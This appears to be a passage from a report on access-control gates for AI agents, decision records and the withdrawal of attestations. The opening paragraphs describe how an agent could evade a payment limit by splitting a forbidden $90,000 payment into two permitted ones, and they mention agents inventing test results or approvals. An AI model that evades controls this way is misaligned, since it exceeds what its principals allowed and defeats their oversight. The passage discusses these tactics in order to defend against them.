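Better sources would not solve this, because no source in the deployment example records what the user meant. The gate's decision depends only on the declared action and the attested facts, so it must treat two requests alike if they match in both, even if one serves the user and the other an attacker. A user could sign an instruction to deploy one exact build, which the gate could check, but people delegate work to agents largely to avoid specifying every action.

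An agent can also split a harmful aim into permitted steps. If Ada may release up to $50,000 per payment, an agent could divide a forbidden $90,000 payment into two of $45,000. A gate can stop this by adding up payments to the same supplier. It must then prevent two agents from using the same remaining allowance. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) proposes checking the allowance and reserving part of it in one indivisible step. Such limits work only for patterns that somebody foresaw, and an agent could still divide the money among several suppliers.

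Salfeld-Nebgen compares this with a physician who writes a formally correct prescription for an illegitimate purpose, and recommends human review of new or unusual patterns. The problem limits the approach but is not a reason to drop it, because the gate still prevents an agent with bad aims from inventing a test result or an approval.

### What a decision record must keep

Some wrong decisions will pass the gate, so people need to be able to find and correct them afterwards. In *Record Sufficiency*, Brandes (2026) asks what the record of a decision must contain to make this possible. The record must be true, and a reader should be able to use it to explain the decision, see its limits, repeat it as far as possible, and challenge it.

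Brandes proposes ten questions for decisions that call for judgement. A deployment that plainly meets every condition needs only the gate's ordinary log, but the urgent security fix with 78% test coverage, described earlier, needs more than that. The table gives possible answers to the questions for that fix.

| Question | Possible answer |
|---|---|
| What did someone claim, and who was it? | The team leader claimed that the fix could go live with 78% coverage |
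| Why was the matter not already settled? | The policy requires 80%, but waiting leaves a known weakness open |
| What material did the decision rest on? | The CI service's attestation and a report on the weakness |
| Who decided? | The engineering director |
| Which rule applied, and how? | The emergency clause, because attackers were already using the weakness |
| What was the result, and what are its scope and duration? | A waiver of the coverage floor for this build until Friday |
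| What does the result not establish? | That the build meets the usual standard |
| What must stay true? | The build does not change, and no better-tested fix becomes available |
| Can someone repeat the decision? | The coverage check, but not the director's judgement of the risk |
| Where, and on what grounds, can someone challenge it? | With the change board, for example by showing that there were no attacks |

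Recording what must stay true for the waiver to apply lets a later reader see that it has lapsed, even if nobody formally withdrew it. For facts that came from attestations, the record should also keep the attestations and the time of each one.

A program can check that the answers are present and agree with one another, but it takes a reader to judge whether they are specific enough. Brandes's original file format accepted a record in which all 19 fields that answer the questions were empty. Brandes then added stricter checks and wrote two flawed records to test their limits:

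- One record falsely described a disputed decision as unanimous. It passed every check, and nothing in it revealed the change. Only an outside record, such as the original log of votes, could do so.
- The other truthfully described a decision that misapplied its own rule. It also passed, but a reader could repeat the reasoning, find the mistake and see where to object.

A good record therefore does not guarantee a good decision, but it can make a bad one possible to find.

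Real records often leave out what a challenger needs. The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to explain their restrictions on users' content and to submit the explanations to a public database. Brandes examined 25 of these statements, each from a different platform. None included a way to challenge the restriction, and 18 had no text explaining why the content broke the rule. The law requires platforms to tell the affected user how to seek redress, but the database has no field for this information. The sample is small, and a language model graded the statements before Brandes checked the grades.

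### Who can contest an attestation

The people with the strongest reason to challenge an attestation may never deal with the gate. In the prescription example, they include the physician whose licence the register wrongly lists as suspended and the patient who needs the drug. The pharmacy, as the relying party, may also hold a conflicting record. The policy should specify which of these parties can object and where.

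Li and Xia propose that a challenge between organizations should identify the exact attestation, the challenger and the grounds, along with any evidence against the attestation, the remedy sought and a deadline for a response. The decision should state who made it, when it takes effect and how to appeal. Both documents stay with the original attestation, which nobody deletes or rewrites. If the organizations cannot agree, the case goes to an adjudicator they named before the dispute began. This is a conceptual design that Li and Xia have not tested on real disputes.

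A policy must also specify what happens while a challenge is open. In one of Brandes's examples, a company stops using a photograph as soon as its licensor or the person in it objects, while an employee's objection only starts a new review. This distinction is sensible, because if every objection stopped an action, anyone could block a deployment by objecting. A worker that finds an attestation suspicious should be able to start a review but not change the attestation's status.

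### When a source withdraws an attestation

The effect on past decisions depends on why the source withdrew the attestation. If a physician's licence ended at 12:01, prescriptions written at 11:00 remain proper. If a compromised scanner reported a clean result at 11:00, the result was unreliable from the start, and every decision based on it needs review. Li and Xia therefore want the attestation's status at the time of the action recorded separately from its current status. The policy must then define how a withdrawal affects earlier actions.

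To find the affected decisions, the organization needs a record of which facts each one relied on. Cancelling everything that followed from a withdrawn fact goes too far, because some decisions have other support. *Stored Is Not Supported* (2026) gives a more precise rule. Let D(v) be the recorded sets of sources that would each be enough to support conclusion v, and let R be the set of withdrawn sources. Then

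v loses its support if S ∩ R ≠ ∅ for every S in D(v)

Suppose a policy accepts a clean result from either of two scanners, A and B, and a deployment had both. Then

D(v) = {{tests, review, scan A}, {tests, review, scan B}}

If scanner A withdraws its result, the deployment still has complete support through scanner B. If the CI service withdraws the test result, both sets of supporting facts fail and the deployment loses its support. Each set must also include the sources that the scanners relied on. If both scanners used the same faulty list of vulnerabilities, withdrawing the list will invalidate both sets only if both include it.

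Removing only the withdrawn fact is not enough either. *Keep Your Receipts* (2026) measured this in a store of linked facts that agents had built. After a source was withdrawn, deleting the facts taken directly from it reduced the share of contaminated queries only from 32.2% to 28.0%. Most of the contamination came from conclusions and summaries that agents had derived from those facts.

In tests for *GitSwarm* (2026), recorded dependencies also reduced the share of an archive that agents had to inspect after a retraction, however long the chain of conclusions. But such records are often incomplete. *Trustworthy Execution of Industrial Agents* (2026) handles this by invalidating results that certainly depend on the withdrawn fact and sending those that possibly depend on it for re-evaluation. The possibly dependent results may not be reused in the meantime.

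A log of what the agent read may not be enough to repair a plan after a fact changes. *When Facts Change, Which Decisions Break?* (2026) describes an agent that selects a supplier partly on a delivery estimate, after which other decisions on spending and approvals follow. If the estimate changes, the log helps to find those decisions, but the best replacement may be a supplier that the agent never looked at.

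Some bad decisions cannot be reversed once they are discovered. A team can replace a faulty build with the previous version, and a bank can sometimes recover a payment, but nobody can take back information that has already reached someone else. After the Trivy attack, Aqua therefore told every organization that might have run the malicious version to replace the scanner and all the passwords and keys that version could reach.
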